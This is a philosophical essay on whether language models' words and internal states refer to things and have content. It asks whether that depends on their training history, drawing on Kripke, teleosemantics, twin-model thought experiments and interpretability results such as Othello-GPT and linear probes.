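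This is the most promising version of the inheritance idea, but it needs qualifying. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, so it directly preserves only a pattern of use. The model inherits a name's reference only if learning the name from people who referred with it, and then using it in the same pattern, is enough to refer to the same thing. Koch also accepts that the continuity depends on how people now build models. Developers could train a model to use an old name for something new.

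"Tom Jones" names a singer, a lyricist and the hero of a novel, and the separate chains for all three feed into the same parameters. The context of a reply often shows which chain it continues, but sometimes nothing does. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that learning from many communities at once might leave much of a model's reference indeterminate, and add that this happens to people on a smaller scale.

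### Reference from the designers

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, thinks Koch misunderstands what training does with text. In Wheeler's view, the text serves only as data about which words tend to follow which. Someone could use his philosophy books to count how often philosophers write "and", and the count would be the same whatever the sentences meant. He supports this view with ChatGPT's own descriptions of how it works, which are not strong evidence, since a chatbot's answers on this subject mostly repeat public documentation.

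The comparison with counting is not very close, because counting produces a number, whereas a language model uses the names again in the kinds of sentence where people used them. A mechanical description of learning also doesn't obviously rule out inheritance. One could describe Luke's reading as the effect of dark marks on his retina, and he would still have learned a name.

Wheeler argues that the names ChatGPT produces refer because its designers meant it to give true and relevant answers and succeeded. He compares it to a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F". The thermostat has no intentions, but it displays a truth because its designers made it to do that. His other example is an email account he shares with his son, who is also called Samuel. Their bank sends automatic messages to the account addressed to "Samuel", and each message refers to one of them and not the other,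 even though nobody at the bank has either man in mind.

The email example shows that a new sentence can refer without anyone intending that particular reference. But the bank's program can distinguish father from son only because each of them once filled in a form. A model's designers have never heard of most of the people it writes about, so their intentions can't connect "Peano" with Peano. At most they could intend, in general terms, that the model use names for whomever the writers of the training text used them for. The training text would then have to connect names with people, as the form does for the bank, and this is very similar to Koch's chain. Wheeler himself accepts that a model's sentences have meaning only because people wrote the training text intentionally.

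### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's past does not generally explain what it refers to, even for people. He starts from the theory that we always explain why one thing happened rather than another. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a disease of the brain, and only about one in ten of them do. If John has paresis and José and Maryan don't, we can explain the difference by the fact that only John had untreated syphilis. But John's untreated syphilis would not explain why he has paresis and someone else with untreated syphilis doesn't.

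The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H2O rather than XYZ, the substitute liquid on Twin Earth, because H2O, not XYZ, was present when people on Earth used the word. But it does not explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen, which was also present every time. Ostertag considers several repairs. One is that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" only for pure samples of H2O. But chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, and even in the laboratory they use the word more loosely when they want a warm water bath than when they are running an isotope-sensitive experiment. To say which of their uses count, we would have to consider what speakers believe and can distinguish, which the appeal to history was meant to avoid.

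This is a convincing objection to the idea that history alone determines reference. Whoever first applied "water" to a sample must somehow have meant the liquid and not one of the elements in it. A language model has an easier task, because it picks up the word long after people have settled this and only has to be connected to their use in a way that preserves reference. Ostertag would say that on Kripke's view this takes an intention, and he doubts that models have any. But he accepts that if they do have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deferring to other speakers, nothing in principle prevents their words from referring. So for borrowed words, his argument depends mostly on how the dispute about intentions is resolved.

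Ostertag's argument is also compatible with content depending on history. In the case of H2O and XYZ, he allows that the past is part of what makes a word refer to a thing, though not the whole of it. This is enough for constitutive dependence, which requires only that the past be a part.

### An internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object to the idea that words are connected to things. They first grant that the argument from history is valid for proper names and natural kind terms, but not for much else. "Democracy" and "love" would trace back to concepts rather than to objects anyone could point at, and "here" means nothing definite when a model produces it, since the model isn't anywhere in the relevant sense. Later they take back most of the concession, arguing that only people refer, and that they can do so only because they have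 internal models of the world, which Baggio and Murphy think current language models lack.

They therefore attribute the difference between the ants' trail in the sand and Luke's message on the phone to the reader, who sees the same shapes in both but suspects that Luke meant something. But if we learned that a fault in the phone had generated the message, we would say we had been wrong to think Luke told us anything. This suggests that whether he told us something doesn't depend only on our reaction. They also object that models work with tokens, which often aren't meaningful units. One tokenizer, for example, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". But the letters of "Peano" don't refer to anything either, and the name they spell still has a history.

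Baggio and Murphy want to be able to assess what models write. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, we should be able to call the sentence false, and not merely false on somebody's interpretation. They suggest that a model's sentences are about whatever they would be about if a person had produced them, although the model does not refer to anything. In this sense, an AI summary of physics papers would be about electrons. That is enough for checking the summary, but it gives no content to the model itself, because the summary's content comes entirely from the language it is written in.

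### Theories made for people

Kripke's conditions mention parents, conversations and intentions because he was thinking about human speakers. In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that existing externalist theories include too many details specific to humans, and that we should look for a more general pattern that machines could also fit. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that rates loan applicants and classes one of them, Lucie, as high risk. SmartCredit has never pointed at anything, and it has no intention to use a term as others do. But people labelled its training cases "high risk" or "low risk" by hand, and training rewarded it for matching the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that this training fixed what SmartCredit's "high risk" refers to, as an initial naming does for a human word.

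Many details remain open. Suppose the programmer mistakenly labels three safe borrowers as high risk. The output might mean *high risk*, which is what she intended, or *high risk or one of these three people*, which is what the cases with that label have in common. Which property the output refers to could also depend on the formula used to score the program's errors. *Making AI Intelligible* proposes choosing the theory of content that would let the system's users gain the most knowledge from it. That choice can depend on circumstances, such as how many applicants belong to a group the program tends to misjudge.

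If this is right, which theory of content applies to a system is contingent, and people and machines may need different theories. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, go further, suggesting that a model could produce the words "Lucie is high risk" without meaning that Lucie is high risk. It might be expressing something that no human language can express. So even if Kripke is right about people, it does not follow that the content of a model's states depends on the past. Anyone who thinks it does has to show that the chain, or something enough like it, matters for models too.

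Choosing a theory by what a tool's users can learn makes good sense for the tool's output but is less attractive for beliefs. We attribute beliefs partly to explain what the believer does, and it would be strange if a model's beliefs changed because the bank using it had changed its lending policy.

### From a referring word to a belief

Even if the word "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano, it doesn't follow that the model has a belief about him. The name also refers to him in a printed encyclopedia, which has no beliefs. Koch, like Mandelkern and Linzen, limits his argument to the reference of words, and if it works, it works even for a system with no mental states.

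Philosophers have separate theories of how mental states get their content and how words get theirs. Earlier defenders of the view that models' words are meaningful tried to show that models satisfy theories of mental content, but Grindrod thinks theories of linguistic content are the right test. Using a word meaningfully relies on a language that already exists, so a system could do it while failing every reasonable test for having mental states with content. This is a good defence of the claim that models produce meaningful text, but it also means that we can infer rather little about what a model believes from the meaning of its text.

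To believe that Peano wrote down axioms for arithmetic, a model would have to treat that sentence as true, for instance by relying on it when answering other questions. Producing the sentence isn't enough, since a model can also write a story in which Peano proves incompleteness, and the name presumably refers to Peano there too. *Making AI Intelligible* accordingly gives separate accounts of how SmartCredit refers to Lucie, how it picks out the property of being high risk, and how it applies that property to her. The account of how it applies the property comes from teleosemantics, not from Kripke.

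The state that the model relies on would also have to be about Peano, but so far the chain reaches only the word. Gareth Evans's version of the causal theory may help. Evans held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. Koch suggests that a model's stored statistics about the words around a name could count as such information. Peano's life and work caused much of what people wrote about him, and what they wrote shaped the parameters that now produce answers about him. This route connects Peano to something inside the model, so it suits beliefs better than a theory about words alone.

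But the word "Peano" also shaped the same parameters, and more directly than the man did. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* concludes that if models have any implicit beliefs, these are about the statistical relations between tokens. To show that a model's state is about the man, someone would have to explain why it is about him rather than the word. This problem hardly arises for Luke, because we already assume that he has beliefs about people. In the model's case, one possible explanation is that training kept the state because it helped the model get facts about the man right, but this again relies on the state's function rather than on the causal chain.

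### Aldo, Bruno and the model with no history

In the twin-text case, the writers in World A got the name "Peano" from people who had used it for Aldo, and the writers in World B got it from people who had used it for Bruno. If Koch is right, training passes on whichever referent the text already has, so the name refers to Aldo in Model A's reply and to Bruno in Model B's. Since the models have identical parameters, what their words refer to would then depend constitutively on the past. The relevant part of the past lies outside the training process, which was the same for both models.

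Other accounts give different results. Wheeler suggests that ChatGPT treats names more or less as descriptions. In that case both models use "Peano" to mean something like *the Italian mathematician who wrote down axioms for arithmetic*, and different men fit this description only because the models are in different worlds. The difference would then come from the models' surroundings and need not depend on their pasts. For Baggio and Murphy, the two replies are about different men, but neither model refers to anyone. Those who think that reference requires an intention, and that models have none, will see no difference in reference to explain. If the two models also have beliefs about Peano, only the chain could make those beliefs differ, because everything else the beliefs require, such as the role of a state in producing answers, is the same in both.

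A model with no training history has no training text, so no chain leads to its words, and when it produces "Peano" it is in the same position as the ants. Wheeler agrees that an accidental duplicate of a language model would not state truths. The rule in *Making AI Intelligible* seems to support the same conclusion, because the duplicate's sentences about Peano would be true only by luck, and people could not gain knowledge by relying on them, however they interpreted the name.

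Baggio and Murphy imagine a case that falls between the two: a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences. They consider it obvious that its fluency would have no philosophical significance. If the trails matched the text about Peano token for token, training could produce exactly Model A's parameters. This model would have a training history, and its states might even have functions that training selected, but no one would ever have used the "Peano" in its training text to refer to anybody. On the chain account, therefore, training is not enough for reference, because the text must also trace back to people who used the name to refer to someone.

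Koch allows that a name in a user's message could pass its referent on to a chatbot, at least for the rest of that conversation. So if someone asks the historyless duplicate who Peano was, "Peano" might refer to Peano in its answer. This depends on whether the duplicate only needs a present tendency to reuse names as other people do, or whether someone must have built it to have that tendency. Even if the tendency is enough, it would not help with a name the user did not bring up, such as Gödel. If the duplicate mentioned both men in one sentence, "Peano" would refer and "Gödel" would not, although the model processes both names in the same way. That sounds odd, but a person who had just heard one name and had made up the other by coincidence would be in much the same position.

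## How training could give internal states a function and a content

Teleosemantics could explain why a state inside a model is about Peano and not just about his name, if training kept the state because it helped the model get facts about him right. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023) develops this idea for language models. The explanation depends on whether training can give a state a function, and on which function it gives.

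### How functions make mistakes possible

In the usual example, a frog snaps its tongue at any small, dark, moving thing. This is normally a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that someone flicks past. We would naturally call snapping at the pellet a mistake, but the frog responds to flies and pellets in the same way, so its present dispositions don't explain why the mistake is snapping at pellets rather than at flies.

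On the theory of function that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe as dominant, a trait's selected function is the past effect that explains why the trait still exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, so the function of hearts is to pump blood. A heart too deformed to pump still has that function. A useful effect isn't necessarily a function. *Learning and Selection* (2008), a paper on whether learning can create functions, gives the example of a Bible in a soldier's breast pocket that happens to stop a bullet.

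Frogs snap at small dark things. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that this habit lasted because the things their ancestors caught were usually flies, or at least nutritious, and not because they were small and dark. The state that triggers the tongue therefore has the function of indicating flies or food, and it fails to do so when a pellet triggers it. Teleosemantics bases the state's content on this function. Without some such standard, the state would only correlate with flies or food, and correlation alone doesn't allow for error. Smoke correlates with fire, for example, but smoke from a stage machine doesn't misrepresent anything.

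### What gradient descent keeps

The nearest thing to natural selection in a language model is gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. Suppose the model has read "The capital of Poland is" and gives the next token, "Warsaw", a probability of $p$. The loss, which measures how badly the model did, is

$$L = -\ln p.$$

The loss is about 1.61 if $p$ is 0.2 and about 0.11 if $p$ is 0.9. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

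To see which internal states this favours, imagine a state that is active, with strength $a$, whenever the text is about Poland's capital. A connection with weight $w$ runs from this state to the score for "Warsaw", which the network converts into a probability. After each prediction, the weight changes by

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} \eta\,(1-p)\,a & \text{if Warsaw comes next,} \\ -\eta\,p\,a & \text{if another token comes next,} \end{cases}$$

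where $\eta$ is the step size. With $a = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.2$, the weight rises by 0.08 when "Warsaw" comes next and falls by 0.02 when something else does, such as "a" in "The capital of Poland is a large city". The rises and falls cancel out if "Warsaw" comes next one time in five. On average, then, the connection stops changing when the model's probability matches how often the word actually appears there. The same calculation also adjusts the earlier connections that produce the state, making it more active in texts where it improved the prediction.

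After many such steps, the connection is strong because it helped to predict "Warsaw" in earlier texts. Selected functions require this kind of explanation, in which something exists because of one of its effects. Not everything in the network has a selected function. If a connection makes no difference to any prediction, the formula leaves it at its random starting value, and none of its effects explain why it is there. Many developers also shrink all the weights slightly at every step, so a connection tends to last only if it keeps improving predictions.

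### Is learning a kind of selection?

*Learning and Selection* argues that most learning does not create functions in this way. On the definition it adopts, selection requires repeated cycles of copying with variation, in which some variants get copied more than others because of how they interact with their environment. Lasting longer isn't enough. Waves grind soft rocks into sand before hard ones, but the hardness of the remaining rocks has no function, because rocks don't reproduce. A pigeon's learning to peck a button for food may well count as selection, since the pigeon tries many behaviours and repeats the ones that get it food. Learning that Paris is the capital of France by reading it doesn't count, because the reader stores the information without first trying out alternatives.

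Pretraining looks more like reading than like the pigeon's pecking, because the text supplies the right token and the formula computes a correction directly, without testing rival answers. *Learning and Selection* requires at least that a copy resemble its original, exist because of it, and have some of its features because the original had them. Each new set of parameters meets these conditions as a copy of the previous set, but each set has only one successor, so there is no population in which some variants do better than others. Reinforcement learning is closer to the pigeon's case, because the model can produce several answers to a prompt and the update makes the highly rated ones more likely.

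Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, nevertheless contend that training satisfies the teleosemantic requirement of a selective, evolution-like process. This seems reasonable if the important feature of selection is that it makes traits exist because of what they did. Natural selection does this through copying and competition, but learning could do it in another way. Williams, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, holds that learning from feedback, like natural selection, can determine what counts as success, since both make a disposition last because of its results. This looser standard still has to exclude the rocks, and it probably can, because the waves don't make any rock harder, whereas training builds up a connection in response to what the connection has done.

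If the looser standard fails, a model's states could still have another kind of function. Millikan holds that learned beliefs derive their functions from belief-forming mechanisms that evolution selected. A model's states might similarly derive theirs from a training procedure that people designed for a purpose. Their functions would then depend on what the developers wanted, which is also part of the model's history. But the developers did not have most of these states in mind, so their purposes might do little to determine what any particular state represents.

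New beliefs are also hard to explain by selection. A model can answer questions that no training text raised, and a state that occurs for the first time has no past effects that could give it a function. *Learning and Selection* argues that such a state can't get a function by combining the functions of its parts, such as states for Poland and for being a capital. If parts from several scrapped devices accidentally came together into something that opened cans, each part would have a function, but the whole would not have the function of opening cans. Contents do combine, however, so a new belief might get its content from its component concepts without having a function of its own. A teleosemantic account of language models would probably have to rely heavily on this.

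### Two conditions for content

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. First, it must carry information about that thing, meaning that a causal process makes the two correlate, as with smoke and fire. Second, selection or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Meeting both conditions would show that a system has states with content, but they do not claim that such a system has a mind.

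They think language models easily satisfy the information condition. A model trained only on text has no direct contact with the world, but the people who wrote the text did, and the world shaped what they wrote. Similarly, most people know about enriched uranium only through other people, and their thoughts are still about uranium.

Selection is harder to establish because a model's immediate task is to predict tokens, and a token can be the right prediction whether or not the sentence is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière find the clearest case in fine-tuning. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more truthful one, and an algorithm then makes the chosen answers more probable. States that carry information about the world will persist because they help produce true answers. Such a model can still make things up, just as a frog can snap at a pellet, because something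 can have a function without always performing it.

Grindrod objects that pretraining produces most of a model's abilities, so it would be odd if a marginal procedure like fine-tuning determined whether the model had content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate, since many simple animals have states with content and a complex system might produce impressive results without any. This is a fair reply, but some of the oddness remains. Fine-tuning may leave an existing state almost unchanged, and the state would then gain content while doing the same thing as before. Similarly, the offspring of the first animal with a new snake-detecting state supposedly represent snakes, although that animal did not.

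Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, "more tentatively", that pretraining can sometimes be enough. Many different sentences can describe the same situation, so a network that keeps track of the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorizes sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed internal states that encode which squares each player holds. When researchers altered the state for one square, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. But the rules of Othello strictly determine which moves are legal, and ordinary text has few such rules, so they expect pretraining to be enough only in limited domains.

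They also consider two models that have the same parameters but different training. One has gone through pretraining and fine-tuning, while the other has had only pretraining and has ended up with the same parameters by chance. On their view, any states that get their content from fine-tuning in the first model lack that content in the second. The states of a duplicate with no training, the counterpart of Swampman, would have no content. Content on this view depends constitutively on what kind of training a model had, as well as on whether it had any.

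### Probable continuations and true ones

Williams explains why pretraining is the weaker case. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear of it and most go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. "Warsaw" is now the wrong answer for a model whose task is to name the capital, but it is still right for a model whose task is to predict the next token. In pretraining, $\Delta w$ depends on which token comes next in the text and not on which city is the capital, so pretraining stabilizes probable continuations, whether or not they are true.

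Fine-tuning on human feedback differs from pretraining, according to Williams, because raters judge an answer by what it means and can mark it down for being false. The two kinds of training therefore give models different tasks. If a fine-tuned model and a duplicate that had only pretraining both said "Warsaw", the duplicate would be succeeding at its task and the fine-tuned model would be failing at its own.

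This concerns the whole model's task, which doesn't determine the function of every state inside it. A frog's heart helps it catch flies, but the heart's function is to pump blood. Williams accepts that a purely pretrained model might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, the model could start from the correct capital and then give a wrong answer instead. But it might instead rely on which words tend to occur together, and in most texts the two methods would give the same result.

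Williams suggests testing whether a state represents real capitals or word statistics by using cases where the two diverge. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could alter the model's internal states to fit either the capitals or the statistics more closely, and see which change helped more. A change would help a pretrained model if it improved the model's predictions, and a fine-tuned model if it made the model's answers truer. Duplicate models with different histories would respond identically to every alteration, but researchers would score the responses differently because of those histories. They could therefore reach different conclusions about what the same state represents.

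### A connection borrowed from the raters

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training selects states but argues that it selects them for producing acceptable language. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets goes hungry, so the animal that has the state also bears the consequences of its errors. In fine-tuning, by contrast, a rater compares an answer with her own beliefs about the world, and the model receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world is only derived from hers.

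It isn't clear that borrowing a standard of success prevents a state from having content. A trainer gives a sniffer dog food for sitting down next to explosives. The dog has no stake in explosives, and the trainer decides what counts as success, but something in the dog still seems to indicate explosives. Cojocariu could reply that the dog smells the explosives, while a model receives only text. That is a real difference, but the objection then depends mostly on the model's lack of direct contact, which the uranium example was meant to address. Cojocariu would not accept that example as it stands, because people who learn about uranium from others already have a lot of direct experience to connect it with.

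Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text written on Mars. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states track text about a world rather than the world itself. But a passenger who slept through the journey and thought they were still on Earth would give the same advice. We would say that the passenger had a false belief about the air outside, not that they had no beliefs about air. The example shows that the model's information can go out of date, as can anything learned from books.

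In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) objects more generally that teleosemantics does not explain how a system first comes to represent anything, because it presupposes a system already organized to use its states as representations. The Warsaw example partly answers this objection, because the formula strengthens a useful connection whether or not any state already represents anything. But the example explains only how a useful state comes to exist and persist, and critics of teleosemantics dispute whether this amounts to representing Warsaw.

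### Truth or approval

Even if training gives states functions, it may not determine which functions they have. Imagine two companies that start with the same pretrained model and fine-tune it to say which of two cities is further north. One scores the answers against surveyed coordinates, giving 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. The other gives 1 if raters approve of the answer and 0 if they don't. By luck, the raters are right about every answer that comes up in training.

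In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each step changes the parameters by

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta\, r_k\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the question, $y_k$ is the model's answer and $r_k$ is its score. The last factor is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that answer more probable. If the companies use the same questions and the same random seed, the answers and scores match at every step, so the companies end up with duplicate models, as in the twin-text case.

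Suppose both models contain a state that is active when they are about to give a definite answer and inactive when they are about to say that they don't know. This state might represent the answer as true, or as one that the raters would approve. Someone asks both models whether Rome or New York is further north. The state becomes active, and both reply "New York". Rome is slightly further north, but suppose the raters, like many people, think New York is. If the state's function is to indicate truth in the survey company's model and approval in the other company's model, then it has made an error in the first and worked correctly in the second, although the two computations are identical.

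A good reason to assign the functions this way is that the company that used raters rewarded an answer only if a rater approved it, whereas raters played no part in the survey company's training. But the raters approved the right answers because they had learned some geography, so the positions of the cities also helped to cause their approval. And the survey company checked answers against a record, so its model's state might have the function of matching the record. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) raise a similar worry in *Are Language Models Rational?*, that fine-tuning on human feedback may connect a model only to what the raters believe.

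The same problem arises for the frog. Everything its ancestors successfully caught was a fly, a piece of food and a small dark thing. Williams's test rules out "small dark thing", because being small and dark was not what made the habit useful, but it allows both "fly" and "nutritious object". By analogy, approval is a better candidate than truth for the content in the model that raters trained, because approval earned the reward, just as nutrition kept frogs alive. The analogy doesn't conclusively rule out truth, though, because the raters approved the answers for being true.

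Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries about exactly determinate content misguided, because they treat theories of content as scientific theories meant to explain behaviour. That seems right for the frog, since little depends on whether it represents flies or food. It is less satisfactory for a language model, because users would most want to know whether the model is tracking truth or approval in the cases where the two differ. Even if the state's function is indeterminate, the duplicates would still differ, because tracking approval is a candidate for that function in only one of them.

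The example also shows a limit to what history can settle. The scores never differed in training, so part of the case for separating the two functions is that the companies *would* have scored an answer about Rome and New York differently. Millikan objected that anyone who bases a theory on present dispositions has to consider situations that never arise and decide which of them count. A theory based on history seems to have a similar problem with the past. In practice, raters make mistakes during training, and the two ways of scoring would then usually produce different parameters. The models would no longer be duplicates, and researchers could test for the difference.

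### Beliefs and the standard of truth

Training history might also affect a state's stance by helping to determine whether it is a belief at all. Hofweber and colleagues discuss an argument that the states of a purely pretrained model are not beliefs, even if they represent the world. A belief is defective if it is false, but some other representational states are not. For example, someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake. Pretraining shapes a model's states to capture which tokens follow which, so on this argument a state is defective only if it makes the predictions worse. A false but simple picture of the world might improve predictions more than a true one, so a state could be false without being defective. According to the argument, these states are therefore not beliefs.

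Hofweber and colleagues find the argument forceful but do not think it applies to every language model. Fine-tuning can reward truthful answers, which may make truth a standard for the model's states. A camera might do the same, by making the correctness of those states depend on what is in front of the model. So might training on text that developers have deliberately selected for being true, though Hofweber and colleagues emphasize that it would not be enough for the text to happen to be true.

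One model could meet that requirement while an exact duplicate fails it. Suppose two companies train identical networks on the same encyclopedia, with the same random seed, but one chose the text because it was accurate and the other because it was free. The models have the same parameters, and their states could even have the same contents, but only the first company's model would be a candidate for having beliefs on these grounds. It is hard to justify this difference by selected functions, because the companies' reasons for choosing the text didn't affect which states training kept. The difference is easier to understand if the standard comes from the designers' purposes, just as a can opener is for opening cans because someone designed it for that.

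Hofweber and colleagues also conclude that whether standards of rationality apply to a model depends on its training. Text from the internet contradicts itself, so a model trained only to capture that text has no obligation to be consistent. Suppose a purely pretrained model and a fine-tuned duplicate both represent Paris as being in France and as not being in France. If fine-tuning has made truth the standard for the second model's states, that model is irrational. Standards of rationality don't apply to the pretrained model, just as they don't apply to a toaster.

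One difficulty with the argument is that a similar one seems to apply to people. Natural selection favoured our ancestors' ways of forming beliefs because they helped with survival and reproduction, which true beliefs do not always serve best. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of an animal watching for predators, which does better to raise many false alarms than to miss a single real threat. The strategy works, but the false alarms are still errors because there was no predator. So a state can apparently have truth as its standard even if selection kept it for some further benefit. Anyone who uses the argument to deny that pretrained models have beliefs needs to explain why being useful for prediction rules out a standard of truth when being useful for survival does not.

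## What the present parameters can settle on their own

Several accounts of content leave out the past. If one of them is right, duplicate models have the same beliefs however they were produced, and the historyless model has those beliefs too. Such accounts are also attractive in practice, because researchers can read every parameter and activation in a model they have downloaded but rarely have a full record of its training.

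### Inference, structure and interpretation

The conceptual role view, also known as inferential role theory, bases a state's content on the inferences it takes part in. A state in a language model that leads from "she bought a car" to "she bought a vehicle", but not the other way round, plays part of the role of the concept *car*. Chalmers thinks these theories handle abstract concepts such as addition and democracy better than correlation-based theories do, but that they often leave content indeterminate.

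Structural correspondence accounts start from maps. A map represents a region partly because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. More generally, there is a structural correspondence if some pairing $f$ of internal states with outside things preserves the relations between them, so that for any two states $a$ and $b$,

$$R(a,b) \iff S(f(a), f(b)),$$

where $R$ is a relation between the states and $S$ is a relation between the things. The two relations can be of different kinds. Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations strongly excite each other, so the strength of the connections mirrors closeness in space.

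Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs the best interpretation assigns to it. David Lewis imagined knowing all the physical facts about a man called Karl, and asked how to work out from them what Karl believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only behaviour as evidence. In Daniel Dennett's similar "intentional stance", we treat a system as a rational agent and credit it with the beliefs and desires that best predict what it does. Models A and B in the twin-text case respond identically to every input, so an interpreter who knows only their dispositions has to interpret them in the same way.

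Lewis's version may still depend on the past, though. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, quote his principle of charity, under which we should attribute to Karl, the person being interpreted, the errors we would have made "if our evidence and training had been like his". It is unclear how to apply this to a historyless model, which had no evidence and no training. Chalmers also lists a network's history, along with its weights and activations, among the facts an interpreter could use, so an interpretationist who wants to exclude the past has to do so deliberately.

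### Functions without a history

Selected functions depend on the past, but perhaps another kind of function doesn't. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski starts from the idea that a thing's meaning is what it has been optimized to reflect, and distinguishes two kinds of optimization. Something is historically optimized if a process such as evolution or gradient descent shaped it. It is structurally optimized if we can predict it well by supposing that it scores highly on some goal. For example, we can explain a chess grandmaster's moves by the desire to win without knowing how the grandmaster learned to play. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimized, and so are the states of a model with no training history.

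For a language model, we could measure structural optimization by asking how many random parameter settings would do at least as well:

$$s(\theta) = \Pr\left[L(\theta') \le L(\theta)\right].$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on some chosen text and $\theta'$ is a random parameter setting. If $s(\theta)$ is tiny, the model is highly optimized for predicting that text, and the calculation doesn't depend on where $\theta$ came from. But we have to choose the goal first, because every parameter setting is perfectly optimized for producing the outputs it does produce. Demski's requirement that the goal help us predict the system presumably excludes goals like this, since we would have to know the outputs already to state them.

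A more awkward case is a cloud of gas whose particles drift by chance into the shape "1+1=2". Demski thinks a structural account has to accept that the pattern means something. The hypothesis that gas moves randomly predicts gas very well in general, but the hypothesis that there is a meaningful message better predicts that patch at that moment. James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted Demski's essay, replies that the gas contains no mechanism that produces the pattern for another mechanism to use. A frog has both mechanisms, since its visual system produces states that its motor system uses to aim its tongue. Swampman and the historyless model have both too, so their states would have content and the gas would not. Diacoumis admits that several mechanisms might count as the user of a given state, and that theories based on history have a way of choosing between them.

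The structural account also leads to a different conclusion about the two companies that trained duplicate models to compare the latitudes of cities, one by rewarding true answers and the other by rewarding answers that raters approved. Both models wrongly said that New York is further north than Rome, as the raters would have. The hypothesis that the models are optimized for approval predicts this answer, unlike the hypothesis that they are optimized for truth. If other answers followed the same pattern, we would have to treat both models as tracking approval, even though raters played no part in training one of them. This treats identical computations alike, which is an advantage, but it makes it harder to explain why the survey company would be right to call the answer a malfunction.

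### Reading the present state of a network

Researchers look for content in a network's present states mainly by probing and by intervening. A probe is a separate, usually simple, program that takes some of the network's activations and predicts a fact about whatever the network is processing. A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations. Researchers choose $w$ and $b$ to fit examples for which they know the right answer, and then test the probe on new ones. If it does well, the activations carry the information, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers change the activations and let the rest of the network run. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a model that has read "I ate these". If editing the state for "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" more likely than "apples" as the next word, the model was using that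 state to keep track of number.

Othello-GPT, a small model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, is the best-known early example of both methods. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on 20 million randomly generated legal games, without any information about the rules, the colours or the layout of the board. Its top choice was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% afterwards. The researchers also trained a version without the games that begin with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on test games was still 0.02%, so it can't simply have memorized games.

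Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Next they altered the activations to change the probe's output for one square, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors in the predictions from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well for positions that no legal game could reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

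Language models trained on ordinary text have similar states. Gurnee and Tegmark (*Language Models Represent Space and Time*, 2023) ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude. The probe for the largest model achieved an $R^2$ of 0.91 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average) on places not used for fitting. Probes for the years in which historical figures died reached 0.84, but probes for locations within New York City reached only 0.36. They also found single neurons that track time. When they fixed one of these neurons at different values in the smallest model, the model predicted different decades for a song, a film and a book.

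More recent methods can follow a whole computation. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work from 2025 in which Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues traced the intermediate steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model combined separately stored facts to answer a question, and it activated features for rhyming words before writing the line that led up to them. The same core features were active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, which is hard to explain if the model only tracks which words occur together in one language. In 2026, Karvonen and colleagues trained language models, called "activation oracles", to take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These oracles can reveal misalignment that fine-tuning has introduced. They can detect an event in a model's past only if it left a trace in the parameters, so they would give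 the same answers about Model A as about Model B.

Goldstein and Levinstein also mention evidence that Othello-GPT relies on thousands of narrow rules as well as a model of the board. This evidence complicates the claim that its states form a single coherent structure, though Li and colleagues' interventions still show that it uses the states for individual squares.

### What makes a state a belief

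A state can carry information about the world without being a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for belief, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

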